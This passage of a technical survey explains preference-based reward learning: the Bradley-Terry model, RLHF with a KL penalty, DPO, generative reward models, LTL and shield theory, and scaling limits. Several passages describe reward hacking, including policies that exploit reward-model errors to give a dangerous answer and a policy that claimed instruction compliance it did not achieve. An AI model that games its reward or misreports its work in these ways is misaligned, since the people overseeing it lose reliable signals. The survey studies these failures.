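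The loop has to keep running because a better policy reaches situations that no earlier clip showed. Splitting the work this way also saves labour, because the agent can practise for thousands of hours on predicted rewards while people judge less than 1% of what it does. To make good use of people's time, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked for comparisons of the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

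### From choices to scores

The reward model gives each step a score, and the score R of a clip is the sum over its steps. The Bradley-Terry model turns two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two clips' scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that people choose A half the time. If A scores 1 higher than B, it predicts 73%, and if A scores 2 higher, it predicts 88%. Adding 5 to every clip's score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues shift the scores to an average of zero before the agent trains on them.

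For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Training adjusts the network to make the total loss as small as possible. Suppose the model scores clip A 2 points above clip B. The loss is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B. A training step moves each score by the learning rate times the probability the model gave to the answer the person didn't choose. With a learning rate of 0.5, picking A raises A's score and lowers B's by 0.06 each. Picking B lowers A's score and raises B's by 0.44 each, which shrinks the gap to 1.12 and reduces the predicted probability of choosing A from 88% to 75%. In a real network, the scores of all clips depend on the same weights, so each answer also moves the scores of clips that resemble A or B.

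If ten people judge the same pair and nine choose A, the gap that fits best is log 9, or 2.2. If eight choose A, it is 1.4. If all ten choose A, no gap is large enough, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A single wrong click can then have a large effect on the scores, since at a gap of 10 it produces a loss of 10. The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time limits that loss to 3, and at so large a gap the click hardly moves the scores.

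### What two clips of the coffee robot leave open

Say a person watches the robot take the clean route of six steps in clip A and the four-step route across a decoration in clip B, and chooses A. Here are three simple reward models that all explain the choice equally well:

| Reward per broken decoration | Reward per step | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
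| −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 88% |
| 0 | +1 | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| −4 | −1 | −6 | −8 | 88% |

The first model penalises only breakage. The second ignores breakage and rewards long walks, so a robot trained on it would wander the corridors as long as it could. The third is closest to what most people would want, but it still lets the robot break a decoration whenever the detour takes more than four extra steps.

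More answers about the same two clips cannot separate these models, but a comparison of two clean routes, one of four steps and one of six, could. The first model predicts an even split, the second an 88% preference for the longer route and the third an 88% preference for the shorter one. This comparison is only possible if the robot happens to walk a short clean route, and there is always another reward model that fits the labels. For example, if every decoration in the office stands on a blue carpet, the labels fit a dislike of blue carpets just as well.

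Comparisons of text have the same gap. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a rater weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, while the model learns only which answer won, and so may come to favour long or polished answers. They tested ten language models on a public set of human preferences about a chatbot's answers. All ten scored below 0.74 on the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four measurements (length, toxicity, whether the answer refuses, and its similarity to the question) raised the best score to 0.84. This improvement does not show why the measurements help. Length, for example, may help to predict a choice because people like long answers or because careful answers tend to be long.

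### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues were the first to make this method work with deep networks on complex behaviour. They took eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, hid the rewards from the agent, and used them only to measure how well it had learned. They also blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed episode endings that would have signalled failure to the agent.

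On the robot tasks, 700 human answers brought the agent close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward itself. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to success, and so offered more guidance along the way. On the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the agent did better with human answers than with the program's because the raters had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

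The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human answers the agent improved on most of them, though usually a little less than with the same number of answers from the program. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, the agent never matched the results of training on the true reward, even with the program's answers. In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human answers failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, however, the agent trained on human answers overtook more cars than the one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely earns any reward, but the raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

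The raters in these tests applied written rules by eye. For one walking robot, their instructions gave first priority to moving the robot's centre to the right and used its height to break ties. These results show that a network can recover a known objective from comparisons. Three new behaviours provide the evidence that comparisons can also work without a written rule. A one-legged robot learned repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in *Enduro* learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results from videos, so these are demonstrations more than measurements.

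The team also tried collecting every answer at the start of training. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so its rallies were endless. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the agent maximised that part.

### Language models and the KL penalty

For a language model, the prompt x serves as the state, and the whole answer y is usually treated as one action. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y).

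In an early version, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more options. With 5,000 such choices, a model learned to continue stories in a requested style, and people preferred its texts to those of the original model 86% of the time. With 60,000 choices between summaries, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, possibly because some raters checked accuracy by looking for copied sentences. Ziegler and colleagues warn that success with the same group of raters shows that a model has fitted their judgements, which may not capture what the designers care about.

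Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned the method into the three stages that became standard. At OpenAI, 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, the language model was trained on 31,000 prompts, without human labels, to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred the new models at about the same rate, which partly addresses the concern about using the same people to train and evaluate a model.

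The last stage maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over prompts and answers, π is the policy in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers, so in practice each answer earns

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The penalty is largest for answers that the policy now produces far more often than the starting model did. With β = 0.05, the value used in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.23 points.

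Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because the raters judged only style and the penalty kept the stories coherent. But the penalty does not discourage an answer that is fluent, false and already common in the starting model's output, so it cannot replace a reward that penalises falsehood.

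The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula shows how strongly training amplifies small differences. Take two answers that the starting model produces equally often, with a score gap of 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer the better one 52% of the time, which is close to indifference. With β = 0.05, the best policy produces it 88% of the time when it chooses between the two. With a gap of 1, the other answer all but disappears. Small errors in the reward model therefore grow as well, which is one source of overoptimisation, where the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a weaker penalty of 0.0325 with its larger reward models, in line with earlier findings that better reward models are harder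 to exploit.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the best policy to express the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. The remaining loss contains only the policy and the starting model:

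−log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Training raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. The change is larger when the policy currently ranks the two answers in the wrong order, just as a surprising label changes a reward model more than an expected one does. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

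DPO trains the policy without a reward model, reinforcement learning or newly generated answers. It keeps the human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry assumption and the KL penalty, which is built into the loss. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat the longer procedure on summaries and short dialogues. Its standard form learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody labels the new kinds of answers that the policy starts to give. It also produces no separate reward model that developers could test before training the policy or reuse to rank other models' answers.

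### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

*RRC* (2026) divides current reward models into discriminative ones, which output a score directly, like those described so far, and generative ones, which write an assessment in words. A typical generative model reads two answers, explains their merits and ends with a verdict, "A" or "B". Developers can turn the verdict into a number by taking the log-probability the model gives to "A", as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes.

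*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model to reason at length before giving its verdict. The model first sorts each question into one of two types. For mathematics, code and other questions that need reasoning, it works out its own solution and compares both answers with that. For conversation, it writes a weighted list of criteria and applies them. Training starts with about 8,700 worked examples from stronger models, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not. On three benchmarks made of answer pairs, the best version averaged 81.5% accuracy, against 78.8% for the best discriminative model, which was about twice its size. It led only on RM-Bench, the benchmark with the most reasoning, by 84% to 71%. The discriminative model was slightly better on one of the other two benchmarks and clearly better on the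 other. Written reasoning seems to help most where the model can check correctness itself.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *EnGRICH* that, because there are only two possible verdicts, a model often picks the right one even when its critique is unreliable, and training then reinforces the critique. They use 12,000 comparisons with human-written critiques to train a second model, which lists the points a good critique should cover and checks them one by one. If m points are right, u missing and e wrong, the critique scores 2m / (2m + u + 2e), so three right, one missing and one wrong gives 0.67. The score adds to the reward only when the verdict is correct, so a persuasive argument for the wrong answer adds nothing. The method improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks the team tried.

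Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, move closer to written rules. Their system derives hard rules and graded principles from the instruction before processing any answer, and it runs a program to check mechanical requirements such as word limits. Each hard rule met adds 1 point, while all the principles together add less than 1. An answer that meets two rules and does moderately well on the principles therefore scores about 2.5, which beats the 1.99 scored by an answer that meets one rule and does perfectly on the principles. Further training made the rubrics better at predicting people's choices but less similar to rubrics written by experts. Accuracy on comparisons was also a poor guide to how well the trained policy followed instructions. The policy trained with the most accurate rival reward model claimed to comply with instructions but followed them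 less well than before training.

Other designs keep a numerical score but make it easier to inspect. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rates an answer on ten named concepts, such as correctness, safety and verbosity, and adds up the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. The model learns each concept from labels marking which answer is better in that respect. For the coffee robot, separate labels for "breaks less" and "walks further" would let the designer see which of the two the reward model relies on. Someone has to name the concepts in advance, much as a rule-writer names propositions, and the explanation cannot include a concept nobody has named. In the experiments a language model supplied the concept labels, so the results do not show how well the concepts match human judgement.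 Choosing the most informative labels helped the model learn the concepts faster but made little difference to how well it predicted preferences.

A score gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference whether the prediction is based on thousands of similar comparisons or is a guess about an unfamiliar case. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) adds a second output for confidence. The two outputs define a probability distribution over the preference rate. Its mean is the usual Bradley-Terry prediction, and its width depends on the confidence, expressed as a concentration. At a mean of 73%, a concentration of 2 gives a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and a concentration of 50 gives 6. A training penalty keeps the model from becoming certain. At the setting used in the paper, a label accompanied by a single example pushes the prediction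 towards 92% instead of 100%.

Users can also steer this model without retraining by showing it example comparisons. On RM-Bench, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, barely above the 70.2% of an ordinary reward model that needed no examples. Its main advantage is that users can change its standards, but they can also change them for the worse. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed them with up to 89% accuracy.

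### What the method assumes

Real raters differ more than the Bradley-Terry formula allows for. The formula treats people as consistent apart from random noise, so the same difference in reward should produce the same split of choices whoever is judging. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired raters only 38% to 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

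The model also puts every option on one shared scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the score gaps add up, and the model must predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer C to A instead, no set of scores fits all three preferences. A single scale also cannot represent disagreement among raters. When half of them always choose the quick route and half always choose the careful one, the best-fitting gap is 0, the same as if every rater were indifferent. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly describe their models as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with human values in general.

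The reward can depend only on what the rater and the model are shown. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only events they could see in the clip, so a rater would not penalise the coffee robot for breaking a vase just before the clip starts. The researchers also removed the original penalty for large joint torques from the simulated robot tasks, because nobody can see torque in a video.

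## What has been proved about expressing and learning objectives

Reward models, reward machines and formulas each have a fixed form that can express only some goals. For some of the goals they can express, nobody can guarantee in advance how much experience or how many human comparisons an agent will need to learn them. Researchers have proved results on both problems, and most of the proofs rely on examples small enough to follow by hand.

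### Which rankings of policies a notation can express

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 formalisms for stating an objective. They treat an objective as a ranking of policies, with ties allowed. One formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. They compare whole rankings because training often stops short of the best policy, and ranking the weaker policies correctly gives the agent a better signal during training.

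No practical notation can express every task that the others can. Reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards (which rank policies by their average reward per step over an endless run) can each express a task that the other two cannot. More expressive notations exist, such as a direct ranking of all possible policies, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise them in general.

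A simple example separates LTL from the other two. At each step a robot either rings a bell or waits, and nothing else changes. The environment therefore has one state, and a policy is a probability x of ringing at each step. The task is to ring at least once, written ◇ring in LTL. The robot eventually rings with probability 1 if x is above 0, however small, and never rings if x = 0. LTL therefore ranks all policies with x above 0 as equal, and all of them above x = 0.

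No reward machine with a discount factor below 1 can give this ranking. Suppose one did, and every policy with x above 0 had the same expected return, say 5. As x shrinks towards 0, the robot's first thousand steps look more and more like those of a robot that never rings, and discounting makes the later rewards negligible. The robot that never rings must therefore also have a return of 5, so it ranks equal to the others. A limit-average reward can't give this ranking either. If ringing earns a points and waiting earns b, the average is xa + (1 − x)b. This is the same for every x above 0 only if a equals b, and then the robot that never rings earns the same average.

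LTL may not capture what designers want here. A robot that enters the office with a probability of one in a million at each step is as certain to satisfy ◇office as one that goes there promptly, but a person waiting for coffee would prefer the prompt robot.

LTL in turn cannot express most graded values. Suppose the robot chooses among three bells worth 1, w and 0 points per ring, with w between 0 and 1. Each w ranks policies differently, because always ringing the middle bell is exactly as good as ringing the best one with probability w and the worst one otherwise. LTL formulas are finite strings of symbols, so they can all be put in a list, and no list can contain every number between 0 and 1. Most values of w therefore have no LTL formula, but a one-state reward machine or a limit-average reward can express any of them.

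Limit-average rewards ignore the start of a run. If a robot breaks a vase on its way to a room where it then stays for ever, the average does not change, but a discounted reward machine can count the vase. But if a robot gets 1 point for every step it spends in the room, a limit-average reward ranks all robots that enter with some probability above 0 as equal, and above one that never enters. The argument about the first bell shows that reward machines cannot produce this ranking.

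*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls reward machines less expressive than LTL, but it compares the sets of sequences that each notation can pick out, whereas Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of policies. Unlike LTL, reward machines cannot pick out endless runs, such as those in which a robot returns to its charger infinitely often (□◇charger). The thesis's comparison leaves out the main strength of reward machines, which is grading runs. LTL also has a gap, since no formula over a lamp alone can check that the lamp is on at every second step, whatever happens in between, although an automaton with two states can.

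Most learned rewards have the limits of Markovian rewards. As Subramani and colleagues point out, many reward models, including the one Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip, take a single transition and return a number, which assumes that some Markovian reward fits the task. With one bell, such a reward cannot make ringing half the time better than every other policy, because the return is linear in the probability of ringing, so always ringing or never ringing does at least as well. A regularised objective can, because it also subtracts a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities. The KL penalty for language models works similarly. Treating a language model's whole answer as one action also avoids part of the problem of history, because the score can then depend on every word of the answer.

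### Disagreements that no score can fit

A reward model that sees everything relevant can still fail because of how its raters disagree. Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare a quick, a clean and a quiet route for the coffee robot:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | quick | clean | quiet |
| B | clean | quiet | quick |
| C | quiet | quick | clean |

Raters' combined preferences can form a cycle even when each rater's own preferences are consistent. For example, two thirds of raters may prefer a quick route to a clean one, two thirds the clean route to a quiet one, and two thirds the quiet route to the quick one. No set of scores can fit this cycle, so the best a reward model can do is score all three routes equally and predict an even split for each comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart,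 2026) gives an example of such a cycle with the same proportions.

Dong and colleagues study how finely a reward model distinguishes answers. The network turns each answer into a list of features and computes a score from them. Two answers with the same features get the same score, so the model can't represent any preference people had between them. Richer features preserve more of these preferences, but they also make more answers distinct, and preferences among distinct answers can form cycles that no score can fit. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's excess loss is exactly the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to these cycles. They also prove a lower limit on each part. As features are added, the limit falls for lost information and rises for cycles.

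A larger representation can therefore be worse. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets (jokes, sushi and chatbot answers), the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. The same trade-off applies to DPO, which has no separate reward model. Training the features and the score together is not guaranteed to find the best size.

### Why endless goals have no general guarantee

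Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked how much experience an agent needs to learn to satisfy a goal already written in LTL. Their standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For any tolerance ε and failure rate δ the user chooses, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must meet these requirements in every environment, without knowing the transition probabilities.

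Yang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists only for formulas with a finite horizon, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the formula is true. "Deliver the coffee within 30 steps" has a finite horizon. "Eventually deliver the coffee" and "never break a decoration" do not, because a delivery or a breakage can always come later.

The proof uses two environments that look the same until something rare happens. In a version with the coffee robot, the robot stands in a hall with two doors that stick. Each push opens a door with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. One door leads to the office and the other to a storeroom that locks behind the robot. The office is on the left in building A and on the right in building B. A robot that knows which building it is in can push the correct door until it opens, so it reaches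 the office with probability 1 however small p is.

A learner that has not yet seen a door open has the same evidence in both buildings. Whatever it decides then, its chance of choosing a near-best policy is at most one half in at least one of them. After N pushes, the chance that it has seen a door open is at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, this is 9.5%. In at least one of the buildings, the learner therefore finds a near-best policy at most 55% of the time. A simulator that can start in any state does not help, because it can only sample the same rare transitions.

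To bring the failure rate down to δ, the learner needs at least log(2δ) / log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 16,000 samples if p is 0.0001 and 1.6 million if p is 0.000001. The number of samples an algorithm is guaranteed to need at most must not depend on p, so any fixed number is too low when p is small enough.

The rule "never enter the storeroom" has the same problem in the same two buildings. Yang and colleagues construct similar pairs for other formulas without a finite horizon. Every such formula allows a pattern of steps that an agent can repeat any number of times while the formula could still turn out true or false. This pattern takes the place of the hall, with one exit leading to a continuation that makes the formula true and the other to one that makes it false.

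If a formula has a finite horizon, software can turn it into an ordinary reward task with a fixed number of steps, and PAC algorithms for such tasks already existed.

Yang and colleagues also tested published LTL algorithms. In an environment like the one with the two doors, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples an algorithm needed to find a near-best policy 90% of the time. The number rose steeply as p fell.

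### Ways round the result

The simplest workaround is to set a deadline, which the designer has to choose. Deadlines make plain LTL clumsy, though. For example, "stay in the corridor for 100 steps" needs a formula with 100 parts. Yang and colleagues point to more compact languages that keep the guarantee.

Discounting also restores a guarantee, but by making rare events matter less. If the robot in the hall gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office, with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, even the best policy has an expected return of only 0.0099, because the door usually opens so late that discounting removes almost all of the reward. A learner that chooses the wrong door loses less than 0.01, so a guarantee with a tolerance of 0.01 holds for any policy, including one that never reaches the office. Several LTL algorithms use a discounted objective that approaches the LTL goal as a parameter approaches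 its limit. Their policies become optimal for the formula in that limit, which no training run reaches.

Extra knowledge of the environment helps more. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then 459 pushes leave less than a 1% chance that neither door has opened. Yang and colleagues cite one algorithm that must be given such a minimum probability and another that must be given the time the environment takes to settle into a steady pattern. A third stops after a fixed time and reports an upper bound on the gap between its policy and the best one, but this bound can be as large as 1, which is uninformative.

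Yang and colleagues note that limit-average rewards also have no general guarantee without further assumptions about the environment. The later thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* proves that its algorithm is optimal for LTL goals. According to the thesis, earlier methods with such proofs were impractical because they needed a great deal of experience and nobody knew how to set their key parameters. The thesis's optimality proof is compatible with the theorem of Yang and colleagues, because an algorithm can lead to the best policy even if no limit on the number of steps holds in every environment.

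### What shields can guarantee when some risk is acceptable

A shield that allows no risk can make every policy safe without ever interfering with a policy that is already safe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that this combination is impossible in general once the designer accepts some risk. For every risk limit between 0 and 1, they give a five-state environment in which no shield has both properties, even though the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

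Suppose a lift takes the coffee robot to one of two floors, each with probability 0.5. On each floor the robot can take a safe route or a short cut that is certain to break a vase, and the designer accepts a 50% risk of breakage per run. A policy that takes the short cut on only one floor, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both floors always breaks a vase.

On the first floor, the shield can detect that the robot is choosing the short cut, but not what the robot would have done on the second floor. If the shield allows the short cut on both floors, it permits the reckless policy. If it blocks the short cut on either floor, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

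Heck and colleagues describe three compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have behaved as safely as possible wherever it did not go. It never blocks a safe policy, but in the lift example it allows both short cuts, so the risk can reach 100%. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other floor and blocks both short cuts. It is always safe, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

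The third compromise is a "saturated" shield, which is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. In the example, it might allow the short cut on the first floor only. Such a shield always exists, but there are usually many, and someone has to decide which policies to favour. Heck and colleagues build towards one from records of what the agent tried to do, adding a choice only if the shield stays safe. The order matters because adding a useless choice early can rule out a useful one later. The shield must also change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it would allow the short cut on whichever floor the robot had reached, and the risk would again be 100%.

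Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove an apparently opposite result. Every policy that their shield admits is safe, and for every safe policy the shield admits one with the same or nearly the same return. The two results are compatible because this shield also requires the agent to divide a budget for the probability of a violation among the possible next states at every step. In the example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to divide it before the lift moves. It can assign 1 to the first floor and 0 to the second, or the reverse, but not 1 to both, because the average would exceed 0.5. The shield therefore has information about the robot's plan for the floor that the robot never reaches.

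The shield also works if the designer does not know the exact transition probabilities. Software samples each action in each state and computes an interval for every probability, and the shield protects against the worst values in those intervals. The guarantee holds only if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they did with 95% confidence in the experiments. The shield is near-optimal only under further conditions, including that the simplified model of the environment does not merge histories that the best policy would treat differently.

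Sampling can never prove that an event is impossible. If the robot passes a vase 1,000 times without touching it, the 95% interval for the chance of a collision still extends up to 0.37%. Over a run with 100 such moves, the risk could be as high as 31%, and getting that upper limit below 5% would take about 7,200 passes without a collision. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition. Knowing a minimum probability also makes LTL goals learnable in the building with the sticking doors.

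Tests of the shields used media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. When a shield could be built, it kept the agent within the limit, and rewards rose with more samples towards those of a shield built from the exact probabilities. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards but frequently violated the safety limit when data were limited. The tests used only three training runs per setting and 15 episodes per measurement, so they give little evidence about rare failures.

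### How much a policy can gain from comparisons

A reward model's limits depend on how many comparisons people have supplied. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on what a policy can gain from them:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm is natural, and the symbols have these meanings:

- The gain is the average true reward of the policy's answers minus that of the starting model's answers.
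- σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers.
- K is the KL divergence from the starting model that the policy is allowed.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the probability that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. It has nothing to do with the p of the sticking doors.

The proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from the same normal distribution, and that whoever selects the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which answers will suit a later prompt. It has two parts, one for K and one for M.

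To gain reward, a policy must move probability towards better answers, which increases its divergence. When rewards are normally distributed, very good answers are so rare that each further gain requires a larger increase in divergence. The proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, where K is the divergence and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. This limit is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

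For the other part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the other answers, so choosing one of them brings no gain on average. Even if the comparisons showed which of the 2pM answers was best, the gain would be small, because the highest of n normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 log n).

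If p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is 4.45σ with 10,000 comparisons and 5.39σ with 1,000,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by 21%. Doubling the 4.45σ ceiling would take about 80 quadrillion comparisons.

The formula also suggests how far to let the policy move. With 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2M) is 9.9, so a KL budget above that cannot raise the ceiling further. Optimising beyond that point makes the policy more likely to exploit the reward model's errors. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that true reward first rises like √K and then levels off or falls.

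Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve this slow growth with well-chosen comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, for example, people could judge every pair among 141 answers. The resulting lower limit has the same form as the ceiling, and for large K and M the two differ by a factor of at most about √2. Random noise in people's choices reduces what a policy achieves with a given amount of data but does not change the form of the law.

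To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. For each of 128 new prompts, the trained models chose the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the large model measured the true gain. The researchers fitted a curve of the form a + b√(log M) to the highest gain for each amount of data.

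The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and 95% to 96% when noise reversed about a third of them. Formulas in which the gain grows in proportion to M or √M did much worse. For the smallest model with noise-free labels, for example, they explained 57% and 80%.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. A curve based on log M fitted the smallest model's results almost as well as the square root without noise (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noise, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M. The constants a and b were also fitted freely, so the fit tests how the gain grows but not how high the ceiling is.

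The experiments also differ from the mathematical model used in the proof. They used test answers that appeared in none of the comparisons, and in the model a policy cannot gain anything from such answers. Real reward models generalise from similar answers, and Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this. The experiments also did not train a language model on the rewards, but only selected or reweighted existing answers. They therefore support slow growth with more data, but the exact ceiling depends on assumptions that real language models do not meet.

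### Small errors in the reward, large losses for the policy

More comparisons usually make a reward model more accurate, but accuracy on average does not ensure a good policy. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that shows this for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. The estimated reward converges to the true one as comparisons accumulate, yet a policy trained on the estimate can fail. Training on a cautious estimate, which lowers the reward where data are scarce, succeeds if the comparisons cover the behaviour of a good policy.

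A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to a harmful policy. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. That answer has a true score of −10, but the reward model scores it +10. All other answers have a true score of 0, which the reward model gets right. Its average error on the language model's answers is then only 0.002, and a test on 1,000 random answers would miss the dangerous one 90% of the time. A policy that maximises the reward model's score gives the dangerous answer every time. Its regret, the difference between its true reward and the best possible, is 10.

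The usual KL penalty does not prevent this. With β = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the dangerous answer's probability by e²⁰⁰ relative to the others, so it still gives that answer almost every time. β would have to be above 1.09 to keep the dangerous answer below half of all answers. At that strength, the policy would also gain little from the reward model's correct scores. If two equally common answers differed by a full point in quality, it would give the better one only 72% of the time.

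A stricter limit does give a guarantee. If training never makes any answer more than C times as likely as before, the average error can grow by at most a factor of C. With C = 100, the average error in the example stays below 0.2. But the limit also applies to good answers, so if an excellent answer was just as rare before training, the policy could give it at most 1% of the time.

A KL penalty allows rare answers to become far more common, because KL divergence averages over everything the policy produces. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the consequences depend on how common extreme errors are in the reward model. If the errors are light-tailed, with extreme ones very rare, as in a normal distribution, the best policy can reach any level of true quality as the penalty weakens. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach any reward model score while their answers are no better than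 the starting model's.

Suppose the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x². The starting model then gives an answer with an error above one million once in a trillion tries. A new policy could give such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least about 1,000, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only 0.02. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2.

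A reward model can also work for one policy and fail for another. When it is trained jointly with a policy, it only has to be accurate in the situations that policy reaches. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues showed that reusing such a model to train a new, randomly initialised policy can fail, both in small tabular problems and in continuous control. A good final policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has captured the goal.

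### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

Many of these proofs concern the hardest environment that their assumptions allow. Few robots will face a door that opens only once in ten thousand pushes. If the door opens once in ten pushes, the lower limit on the samples needed for 90% reliability falls from 16,000 to 16. Sixteen samples may not be enough, but the algorithm for which Yang and colleagues plot results reached 90% reliability at every value of p they tried, given enough samples.

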